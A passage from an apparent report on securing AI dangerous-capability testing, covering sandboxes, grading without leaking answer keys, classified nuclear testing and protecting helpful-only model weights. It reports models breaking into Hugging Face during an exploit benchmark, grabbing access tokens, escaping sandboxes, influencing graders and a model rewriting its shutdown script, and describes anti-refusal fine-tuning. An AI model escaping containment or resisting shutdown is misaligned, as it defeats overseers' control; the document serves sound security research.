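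Research work adds many more connections. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that training runs need access to various tools and resources, while thousands of researchers constantly create and change test environments. Every change can introduce a configuration error, and OpenAI's September incident began with such an error.

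OpenAI allows the connections but treats the model as an attacker. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company's stated aim is a strict boundary around the resources an agent may use, which holds even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past it. This standard is much more demanding than containing accidents, and it is difficult to verify because a failed attack shows only that the agents tested did not find a way through.

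### Cost, realism and the limits of isolation

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that if a company cut its data centres off from the internet, it would essentially have to station its research teams inside them, wherever they were. Adler was unsure that the security benefits would justify this burden for a company that accepted it alone. This objection is partly about competition, and it would be much weaker if all the leading developers had to follow the same rule.

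The objection is also weaker for dangerous-capability tests than for training. A training run occupies an enormous number of chips for a long time, while a developer could run its few most dangerous evaluations with a small team and much less hardware. An air-gapped site just for those tests therefore seems more affordable than Adler's example suggests. But it would need its own copy of the model, which would give thieves another copy to steal.

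Offline tests may also be less realistic. A real attacker would have the live internet, with current information and working websites, so a model that performs poorly with stored pages might do better with live access. OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching models to browse, and nobody yet knows how well its stored web will substitute for it.

How much realism a test loses offline depends on its subject. A biology test that already supplies a fixed library of papers loses very little. A simulated network attack can include realistic targets on a private network, though building them takes work. Tests of whether a model can find and use fresh information online probably lose the most. One scientific advantage of using a stored copy of the web is that every model sees the same pages. Developers can also remove published test answers from it, which they can't do with the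 real internet.

A more basic disagreement is whether isolation can be enough. Vaughan argues that making models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline, whereas limiting their reach is an engineering problem with known solutions. That is a good reason to spend money on isolation now. But Vaughan also warns that an air gap protects against AI on the outside, not against a system that its owner runs on the inside. In a dangerous-capability test, the model acts inside the air gap, where the logs, the testing software and other people's experiments are also kept, so each test would still need its own sandbox.

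Even physical separation may not fully isolate a computer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has pointed to academic studies in which isolated computers placed near each other exchanged information. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI*, an Italian report on Brown's remarks, notes that the exchange was extremely slow. It would be a very poor way to steal a large model, and the receiving computer would have to be set up to receive the data. For now, configuration mistakes and forgotten connections are much more likely to cause a failure.

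AISI increasingly tests whether an agent can escape from a sandbox. A successful escape is a valid result in these tests, so the evaluator needs a second, stronger sandbox around the first, and has to be confident that the outer one will hold against a model that has just escaped the inner one.

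## Grading answers without exposing the answer key

A sandbox can keep the answer key away from the model, but grading still requires the key. The usual solution is to send the model's answer to a scorer outside the sandbox, which compares it with the key and outputs only a score.

This protects the key from the model during the test, but not from whoever does the scoring, and it doesn't help if the model had already learned the answers.

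### From answer to score

Inspect's scorers, like its tools, run outside the container. They can grade a one-word answer without using the container, because the model's reply is already in the conversation.

Programming tasks need more care because the scorer has to run a program that the model wrote. The program should run inside the container, while the expected results stay outside. The scorer passes in an input, collects the output and does the comparison outside the container. If a developer copies the expected results into the container, the model may be able to read them.

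AISI tells developers to collect a model's answer by reading its files with the same permissions as the model's own tools. Suppose a task is to obtain a secret code that only the container's administrator account can read. The model could save a link to the file that holds the code instead of the code itself. A scorer with administrator rights would follow the link, find the correct code and award full marks, although the model never read the code.

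Scores can also reveal the answer key. Bricman (2023) points out in *Hashmarks* that someone who changes one answer and resubmits can learn from the new total whether the old answer was right. If a test has 100 four-option questions and reports the number correct, an attacker who first answers A throughout needs at most two more submissions per question, so 201 submissions are enough to reveal the whole key. The test's owner can prevent this by limiting submissions or reporting only a rough score. Written feedback reveals answers much faster, because a comment that the model forgot a particular step discloses that step.

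Experts and grading models have to see all the test material. If the grading model in the imaginary biology test had been another company's online service, the developer would have sent each reference answer to that company 200 times. To avoid this, a developer can run the grading model on the same protected computers that hold the key and apply the same access rules to its logs. The experts should work on those computers too, so that no copy ends up on a laptop.

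This limits the choice of grading model to those the developer can run itself, which usually excludes competitors' best models. A grading model with ordinary safety training may also refuse to read the material. The model under test might include text in its answers meant to influence the grade, and the sample that experts grade by hand is partly a check against this.

### Private test sets and marker strings

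Protecting a test is harder for an evaluator outside the company, which can keep the answers to itself but has to send the questions to the model, usually on the developer's computers. Developers may promise by contract not to train on the questions, and may turn off logging. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that both precautions can fail by accident, letting private test items into later training data. It proposes running the model and the test together in an isolated environment that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The evaluator receives only aggregate scores, and the environment then shuts down permanently.

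Governments are building private test sets as well. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that the US standards agency would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Such a test is fair at first because no model can have trained on the data, but that advantage probably shrinks each time the questions pass through developers' systems.

Test authors can also add a long random code, often called a canary string, to every file. The code would almost never appear elsewhere by chance, so a developer preparing training data can search for it and discard every document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, the model was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it.

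Marker strings depend on cooperation, and they fail when someone copies a question into a forum post without the string. They do not stop a person who wants the answers. For a hazardous test, they may even help a thief, who can search a large stolen archive for the string to find the right files.

### Twenty leaked answers

Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions on a 100-item test without having seen the answers, but the answers to 20 items have leaked into its training data. It gets all 20 of those right, plus 40% of the other 80, which is 32. It therefore scores 52% instead of 40%.

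If the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%, the leak has raised the model's score past the threshold. A model with 40% accuracy would score 50% or more by luck about 3% of the time without a leak, but about 70% of the time with 20 leaked answers. Seventeen leaked answers are enough to bring the expected score above 50%.

If *a* is the true accuracy and *L* is the share of answers that leaked, the observed score is *L* + (1 − *L*)*a*. A developer who knows *L* can recover the true accuracy from an observed score of 0.52 with 20% of answers leaked by calculating (0.52 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.40. But *L* is usually unknown. To check for leaks, the developer can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls, or look separately at any group of items that might have leaked together. For example, 20 correct answers in a group of 20 would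 be suspicious, because a model with 40% accuracy would do that by luck about once in 90 million attempts.

Contamination makes a model look better than it is on an ordinary benchmark, and more dangerous than it is on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The developer may then hold back a useful model unnecessarily. Staff who have seen one false alarm may also blame contamination for the next high score, even if that one is real.

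The inflated 52% score is still partly accurate. If the leaked answers are hazardous procedures, the model can now recite them to a user. But the score overstates how well the model would answer a hazardous question whose answer never leaked, which is normally what the developer wants to know.

### ExploitGym checks how the model got in

A benchmark can avoid contamination by having no fixed answers. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in cybersecurity. OpenAI's models were attempting this benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each task provides a flaw and an input that triggers it, which the model must develop into a working attack.

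The test software generates a secret code, called a flag, for each target and puts it where the model can read it only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. The model proves it succeeded by submitting the flag. Since the software creates the flag for the test, no model can have memorised it, and checking it takes no judgement. Wang and colleagues don't have a complete reference attack for every task. They count this as a limitation, but say it also reduces contamination because there are fewer finished solutions to leak.

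A correct flag shows that the model broke in, but not how. The model may have used an easier flaw in the same program, or copied a published attack. So a second AI agent reads the full record of each successful attempt and the files the model produced, then decides whether the model used the flaw it was given.

This check removed a large share of the successes. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. Counting only accepted solutions more than doubled Mythos Preview's lead, from 16 tasks to 37.

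Most of the rejected attempts were probably not cheating in the usual sense. Typically, a model noticed a more powerful flaw while studying the given one and used that instead. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was useless and searched the program for others. Wang and colleagues regard finding and using another flaw as an important sign of capability in its own right. They still count only attempts that use the given flaw, partly because models may already know about other flaws in old software, and partly because a fixed target makes models easier to compare.

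The figure of 226 is arguably the better measure of danger, since a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. The lower number is more useful to a defender who wants to know whether a particular flaw is serious, though it may slightly overstate Mythos Preview's success. In an audit of 58 attempts, the judging agent used for that model wrongly accepted two that relied on unrelated flaws, while a second agent, which also graded GPT-5.5, made no mistakes.

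Checking how a model obtained a flag matters most when the model steals a solution. Running someone else's working attack produces a genuine flag, so graders can detect the theft only from the record of the attempt. Jingxuan He, a co-author of ExploitGym, told Bloomberg that the team had assumed models would look for shortcuts and had built in a way to detect them. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that, according to He, earlier cheating had stayed within the sandbox and the code supplied with the task.

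The judge can assess only what the record contains, so a model that received help through an unlogged connection might pass. The judge also reads working attacks on real software, so it needs the same protection as any other grader of hazardous material.

### Hashed answer keys

A question about chemistry has a fixed answer, so a test can't generate a new answer for each run. Bricman proposes publishing the answer key in a form that people can check answers against but can't read. This relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code. The same text always produces the same code, but there is no practical way to recover the text from the code. Websites use the same method to check passwords without storing them.

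The process has several steps:

1. Each expert writes questions with answers, hashes the answers and sends the results to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends the questions, without the hashed answers, to the other experts, who answer the ones they can and hash those answers too.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or where their codes don't match.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.
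5. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers and looks for matches.

The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without learning any of the answers. This is an advantage over an ordinary test, where at least one organisation has to hold the complete key.

Before hashing an answer, each expert combines it with the text of the question. This added text, called a salt, gives the same answer a different code under each question, so an attacker can't prepare one table of codes and use it on the whole test.

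A salt doesn't stop an attacker from guessing answers one question at a time. Anyone can hash a guess and compare it with the published code, so a question with four options takes at most four guesses. To slow down guessing, the experts need questions with many possible answers and a deliberately slow hash function. Bricman gives settings that allow about one guess per minute on one core of an ordinary computer's processor. The table gives the longest time a search could take on one processor, and the average would be about half that.

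| Possible answers | At one second per guess | At one minute per guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 6.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 1.9 years |

An attacker who divides the work among a thousand processors could get through a million one-second guesses in less than 17 minutes. Bricman's settings also make each guess use a lot of memory, which raises the cost of searching on specialised chips.

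Language models weaken the protection further because they can list the most likely answers first. A model that usually gets a question wrong on its first attempt may still include the right answer in its first hundred. At one minute per guess, an attacker could check all hundred in 100 minutes.

Bricman replies that hashing only has to make the search less attractive than other ways of finding the information, and that a model which finds the answer in a hundred attempts already had part of the knowledge. This is true, but a novice who gets a hundred plausible answers from a model can't tell which one is correct, and could find out by checking them against the published hashed key. The key works as a free and perfectly accurate grader, and its owner can't withdraw it after publication. A private scorer can limit the number of guesses and record who makes them.

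This method doesn't work for free-text answers. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, so "table salt" would not match "sodium chloride", and two correct descriptions of the same experiment would not match either. Software could ignore capital letters and spaces, but it can't reduce every good explanation to the same words. The method also can't give partial credit. The imaginary biology test asks for procedures of about six steps, and a model that got five right would score the same as one that got none right.

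Bricman therefore asks for answers that are obscure but unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical. These requirements conflict, because experts will write an answer identically only if it is short and standardised, and such answers are the easiest to list and try one by one.

The all-or-nothing scoring does make it harder to train a model to produce the hazardous answers. Someone trying to do so would get no signal that the model was getting closer, and would have to compute a slow hash for every attempt.

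The questions remain readable, so they could draw attackers' attention to dangerous topics (an "attention hazard"). Bricman suggests mixing in many less sensitive questions to spread attackers' effort. But the overall score could then hide how a model did on the most serious hazards. If only 10 questions in 100 concern those hazards, a model could score 90% while getting all 10 wrong, or 10% by getting only those right. Hashing also can't prove that a developer reported its model's score honestly. It seems best suited to moderately sensitive facts that many developers want to test for themselves.

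### Graders who hold state secrets

The people best able to recognise a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons may not be allowed to explain it to the developer. Anthropic therefore sought help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

The NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The agency's staff had access to the model itself rather than only its answers, so they could ask questions based on secret knowledge without sending those questions to Anthropic. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

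After a year of this testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency had prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. The staff used it to build a classifier for conversations with Claude.

The two sides then had to test the classifier, but the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic couldn't share its users' private conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier based on the results and repeated the process.

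An expert can label a prompt as harmful without explaining which detail makes it so, just as an ordinary scorer can return a zero without showing the reference answer. Each label reveals very little, but over many rounds the developer may still learn roughly what the agency considers harmful.

### What the 96% figure means

In this test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful.

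Every error was a missed harmful prompt, because there were no false alarms. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives about 0.73, so roughly 73% of the test prompts were harmful. (Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the share was between 71% and 75%.)

Harmful conversations are much rarer in real traffic than in this test. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare, and most of those are presumably about homework, power stations or the news. When harmful conversations are scarce, the false alarm rate matters far more than overall accuracy, and this test measured it imprecisely. If the test had 300 prompts, for example, only about 81 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign prompts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81.

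If ten of 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics were harmful, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them at the published detection rate. With a false alarm rate of 3.6%, it would also flag about 360 harmless conversations. The actual false alarm rate may be much lower, but the test had too few benign prompts to establish that. Anthropic also did not report whether the final figures came from prompts it had set aside while refining the classifier. If they didn't, the scores could be too high for much the same reason as in the contamination example.

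The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a portion of real traffic, flagging some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A further step, summarising several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team. Because the team's members did not know it was running, their prompts were a more realistic test than the synthetic one, although red-teamers write deliberately worrying prompts and a careful weapons developer would not. Anthropic reported that the classifier performed well on real traffic but did not publish an error rate for it.

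### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, criticised the whole exercise in a WIRED article in October 2025. Khlaaf argued that if the agency's questions drew nothing dangerous out of Claude, the reason might be that Claude had never trained on sensitive nuclear material, so the result would not show that the questions were thorough. In Khlaaf's view, a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge would be a poor safeguard. Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should get access to sensitive national security information.

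The best reply is that a model can be dangerous without exposure to any secrets. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and how the government then classified his work. A language model is trained on far more public physics than Phillips had read, and could help someone select and combine the relevant parts. The agency's experts know which parts those are, so their indicators can be useful even if Claude 3 Sonnet had very little knowledge.

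This answers the claim that there was nothing to guard against, but Khlaaf's point about the evidence still holds. A weak model or a weak set of questions could produce the same reassuring result, and outsiders can't tell which did while the findings remain secret. Asking more capable models the same questions would help. If a later model gave dangerous answers, the earlier result was probably due to a weak model rather than weak questions. The agency could test the questions more directly by training a model on sensitive material inside the secure environment and checking whether they reveal what it learned, but it would then have to guard that model too.

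### Classified testing in 2026

PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported on 27 February that the administration had ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson confirming that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products. The dispute interrupted Anthropic's work with the government and exposed a weakness of relying on secret graders, because a developer that loses access to them can't hire others with the same knowledge.

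Classified testing of other companies' models expanded on 5 May, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact point for AI testing, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support work in classified environments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none, and evaluators from across the government can take part. The announcement does not give the number of evaluations that used classified material.

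A June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), went further by directing several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

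The clear advantage of the classified process is that secret test items are very unlikely to appear in training data. But the order requires the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework by early August and had still not released it in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose which companies took part.

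Keeping the standard secret is harder to justify than keeping the questions secret. A general description of the capability that makes a model "covered" needn't reveal any test items, and it would let outsiders debate whether the threshold is set correctly. Finding errors in the test requires reading the items, but a few cleared specialists from outside the agencies that wrote it could do that without the key leaving the classified system.

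## Models trained to be dangerous for testing

A test reveals little about a model's abilities if the model refuses to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI was preparing to release, on long questions about biological threats. It refused every question and so scored zero, but a version given further training scored higher than human experts.

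Developers make such versions because attackers can try to get around a model's refusals. If a company keeps the model on its own computers, an attacker can still try to trick the model or split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. A helpful-only version gives a rough upper estimate of what those tricks could achieve. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, an attacker can also retrain it. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the results of ordinary tests, in which testers only send questions and read answers, as a lower bound on how dangerous a released model could become.

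The modified weights may be the most hazardous thing a test produces, because a user can get answers to questions the testers didn't think to ask, as well as help correcting mistakes and adapting a procedure to the equipment available. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 65 gigabytes, so they fit on a cheap memory stick, and the model runs on a single data-centre chip. A thief could copy the weights over a 100-megabit connection in about an hour and a half. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warned in 2024 that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The thief can run them without filters or logs, and the developer can't cut off access.

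### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company could not add safeguards or revoke access after the release. OpenAI therefore wanted to know beforehand how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They assumed the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. Whether an attacker could do so probably depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of chip time to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker with several million dollars could pay for that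 run, though not for many failed attempts.

OpenAI's researchers began with anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero while largely preserving its general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in one field at a time, using specialist material and a web browser for biology and practice hacking contests for cybersecurity.

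OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3, which it had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model at the "High" level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
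|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that papers rarely include | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments, based on unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
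| Average of four SecureBio tests | Pathogens, molecular biology and virology | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the last group of tests with OpenAI. These tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out too late.

The model's main weakness was in debugging protocols. It stayed below the expert score of 54% on ProtocolQA, even after training aimed at this skill. The result mattered a lot because, as METR pointed out, o3 had already beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA.

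The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level contests rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which specialised training did not fix. None of the several other elicitation methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on someone else's live system.

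OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues added that the release might increase the biological capabilities of open models, but only slightly. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The comparison probably makes gpt-oss look further ahead of its open rivals than it was, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the others. The study may also have underestimated the worst case, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Restoring them might not have helped an attacker much. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training included about twice as much biology-related material, performed about as well as gpt-oss on the biology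 tests after similar anti-refusal training.

Comparing a new model with existing ones also sets a moving standard, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every developer is allowed to release a model that scores three points higher than the best one available, ten successive releases could raise the top score by 30 points, even though each increase is small.

### OpenAI's disclosures and METR's review

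OpenAI published an outline of its method but withheld the fine-tuned weights. Wallace and colleagues judged that the outline would not help attackers enough to outweigh the benefits of openness. Their judgment seems right, because earlier research had already described several ways to remove refusals. The exact data and settings would have saved an attacker much more work than the outline.

The details of how a dangerous model was trained are harder to guard than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that technical know-how is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that an employee could pass some of it on in a short conversation. A developer that locks away a fine-tuned model should protect the training data and code just as carefully, because anyone who had them could download gpt-oss and recreate the dangerous version.

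METR reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini used in preliminary experiments. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to check ProtocolQA more carefully. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. Another recommendation led OpenAI to add training on finding errors in protocols. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one urgent item only partly addressed.

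That item was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The study shows that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but readers cannot tell how close either model was to the thresholds.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, which the company considered confidential. METR reported that this process did not change its conclusions.

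### What newer open-weight models have changed

The study tested models from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what anyone can download now. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), people in the field widely believed in July 2026 that open models were three to six months behind the leading closed ones. That month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a prominent coding leaderboard, The Wire China reported in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

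In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above High. If open models stay three to six months behind closed ones, one with similar hacking skills could be available for download between December 2026 and March 2027. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

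Some developers have begun to set rules for such releases. DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approval before it releases a model's weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will remove its external filters and retest the model for four kinds of risk before any such release. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

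However, removing external filters does not remove the refusals that a model learned in training. An attacker can remove both, but the policy as described does not call for malicious fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which came out a month earlier, recommends treating worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release.

DeepSeek also compares each new model with the strongest open model available, and applies only its standard procedures if the new model is weaker. The level that triggers extra checks therefore rises whenever a stronger open model is released. If a model matches the leading closed models in any of the four risk areas, DeepSeek may release its weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin below critical thresholds. The company relies on expert judgement to assess this margin and sets no fixed numerical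 limits.

### Keeping the weights from thieves and insiders

Encrypting a test model's weights makes a stolen disk or an intercepted copy unreadable, but staff need to run the model, and the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to do that. The developer therefore also has to control who can start the model and where it runs.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the company's main protections for unreleased weights, including encryption in storage and in transit, logins that require more than a password, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. Requiring more than one approver is particularly useful against insiders, because a dishonest employee would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

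Most testers don't need the file of model weights, because they can send questions through an interface and receive only text, as a customer would. OpenAI restricts this access to authorised staff, reviews their permissions regularly and limits how quickly they can send requests. An interface also lets the company revoke someone's access immediately.

A limit on the number of responses is less effective against a tester who wants only a few hazardous answers. The imaginary biology test needed 1,920 responses, and a limit high enough for that test would also let a malicious tester slip in dozens of private questions. The company would have to find those questions in the logs.

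OpenAI has used the same approach for a commercial product. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company trained to refuse less often, completed 95% of requests in an internal test of sensitive cybersecurity tasks, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, approved customers must pass identity checks and accept monitoring and limits on what they use the model for.

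Separate storage reduces the number of people and programs that can reach a model's files. If a developer keeps a helpful-only model in an ordinary research folder, a break-in anywhere in the research system may expose it. If the model is in a dedicated store with its own keys, an attacker who gets into the research system must still break into the store.

OpenAI's published list covers unreleased weights in general and has no separate entry for models trained to be dangerous. A stricter rule for those models would make sense, but it would achieve little if the original weights had weaker protection. A thief could remove the original model's refusals with some extra training, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

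A model's size provides some protection against thieves with few resources, because larger models need more hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored as compactly as those of gpt-oss, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But running the model would take about 20 chips, each capable of running gpt-oss by itself.

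### Security levels in 2026

The security levels now in use come from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and sorts attackers by their resources, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations. It sets out five security levels, with preliminary recommendations for reaching each.

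Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, first revision May 2026) defines it as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strictly separated systems and data diodes. Such a facility would suit tests of a finished helpful-only model, but malicious fine-tuning would also need a secure place for training.

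These publications are designs, so they don't show that any developer has reached SL5. In its framework, OpenAI refers to general information security standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but does not claim to meet a RAND level. Audits against those standards can show that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but not which attackers it could stop. Anthropic made a more specific claim in February, that its models would be difficult to steal, but the claim did not cover sophisticated insiders. This is a serious gap for dangerous test models because insiders know the most about them.

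### The research model from July 2026

The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing it with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights by 23 July. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it.

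On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed it to researchers. On 29 July, staff shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which they had missed. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Researchers may copy checkpoints to other locations or use them as the starting point for new models, so one model can result in many files. A developer can secure only the copies it knows about, so it is safest to start a register before anyone makes the first copy.

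OpenAI then isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them. Rekeying replaces the encryption keys, so an old key cannot open the newly protected files. This was a sensible precaution because agents in another test had obtained access tokens for a service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

OpenAI described locking the model away instead of deleting it. An encrypted model is safe only while its keys are kept safe, and developers also have other duties to consider when choosing whether to keep or destroy such material.

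### Whether secrecy helps when the base model is public

Keeping OpenAI's modified version of gpt-oss secret may seem pointless, because anyone can download the original and retrain it. Much of the evidence supports this objection. Wallace and colleagues needed only mild adjustments to their training settings to remove the model's refusals, and others had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Most of the improvement in biology came from anti-refusal training and the browser, not from the specialist data.

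Technical defences against retraining are also weak. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that they erode as training continues. An attacker who has the weights controls the data, the method and the number of training steps, so they can keep training until the defence fails.

But retraining is harder for some people than for others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and describes highly motivated attackers as a greater concern. Novices would probably also lack the expertise to assemble some of the data in OpenAI's study. A leaked file would give them the finished model without that work, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology is specifically about what novices could do. A well-funded group would lose only some time and money if the file stayed secret.

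Keeping the modified gpt-oss weights secret also hinders outside researchers fairly little. If retraining is cheap, they can modify gpt-oss themselves and check OpenAI's conclusions, although their training may not be as good as OpenAI's. Publishing the dangerous weights would save both researchers and attackers some effort.

The objection does not apply to closed models. Nobody outside OpenAI can download the July prototype and retrain it, so stealing its weights would give a thief something they could not get through cheap training.

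Even for open models, the objection applies only if the developer has already released the original weights. OpenAI released them only after judging the modified version to be below High. If the results had been alarming, it would presumably have withheld both versions. Under a policy like this, the most dangerous modified weights, for which secrecy matters most, should belong to models that the public can't download. Since a developer doesn't know the result in advance, it has to protect every modified model strictly until the tests are complete.

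This reasoning fails if the developer skips malicious fine-tuning or does it badly. The developer could then release a model that an attacker can make dangerous at modest cost, and securing any modified copy of its own would do very little to prevent that.

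## Destroying or keeping the material

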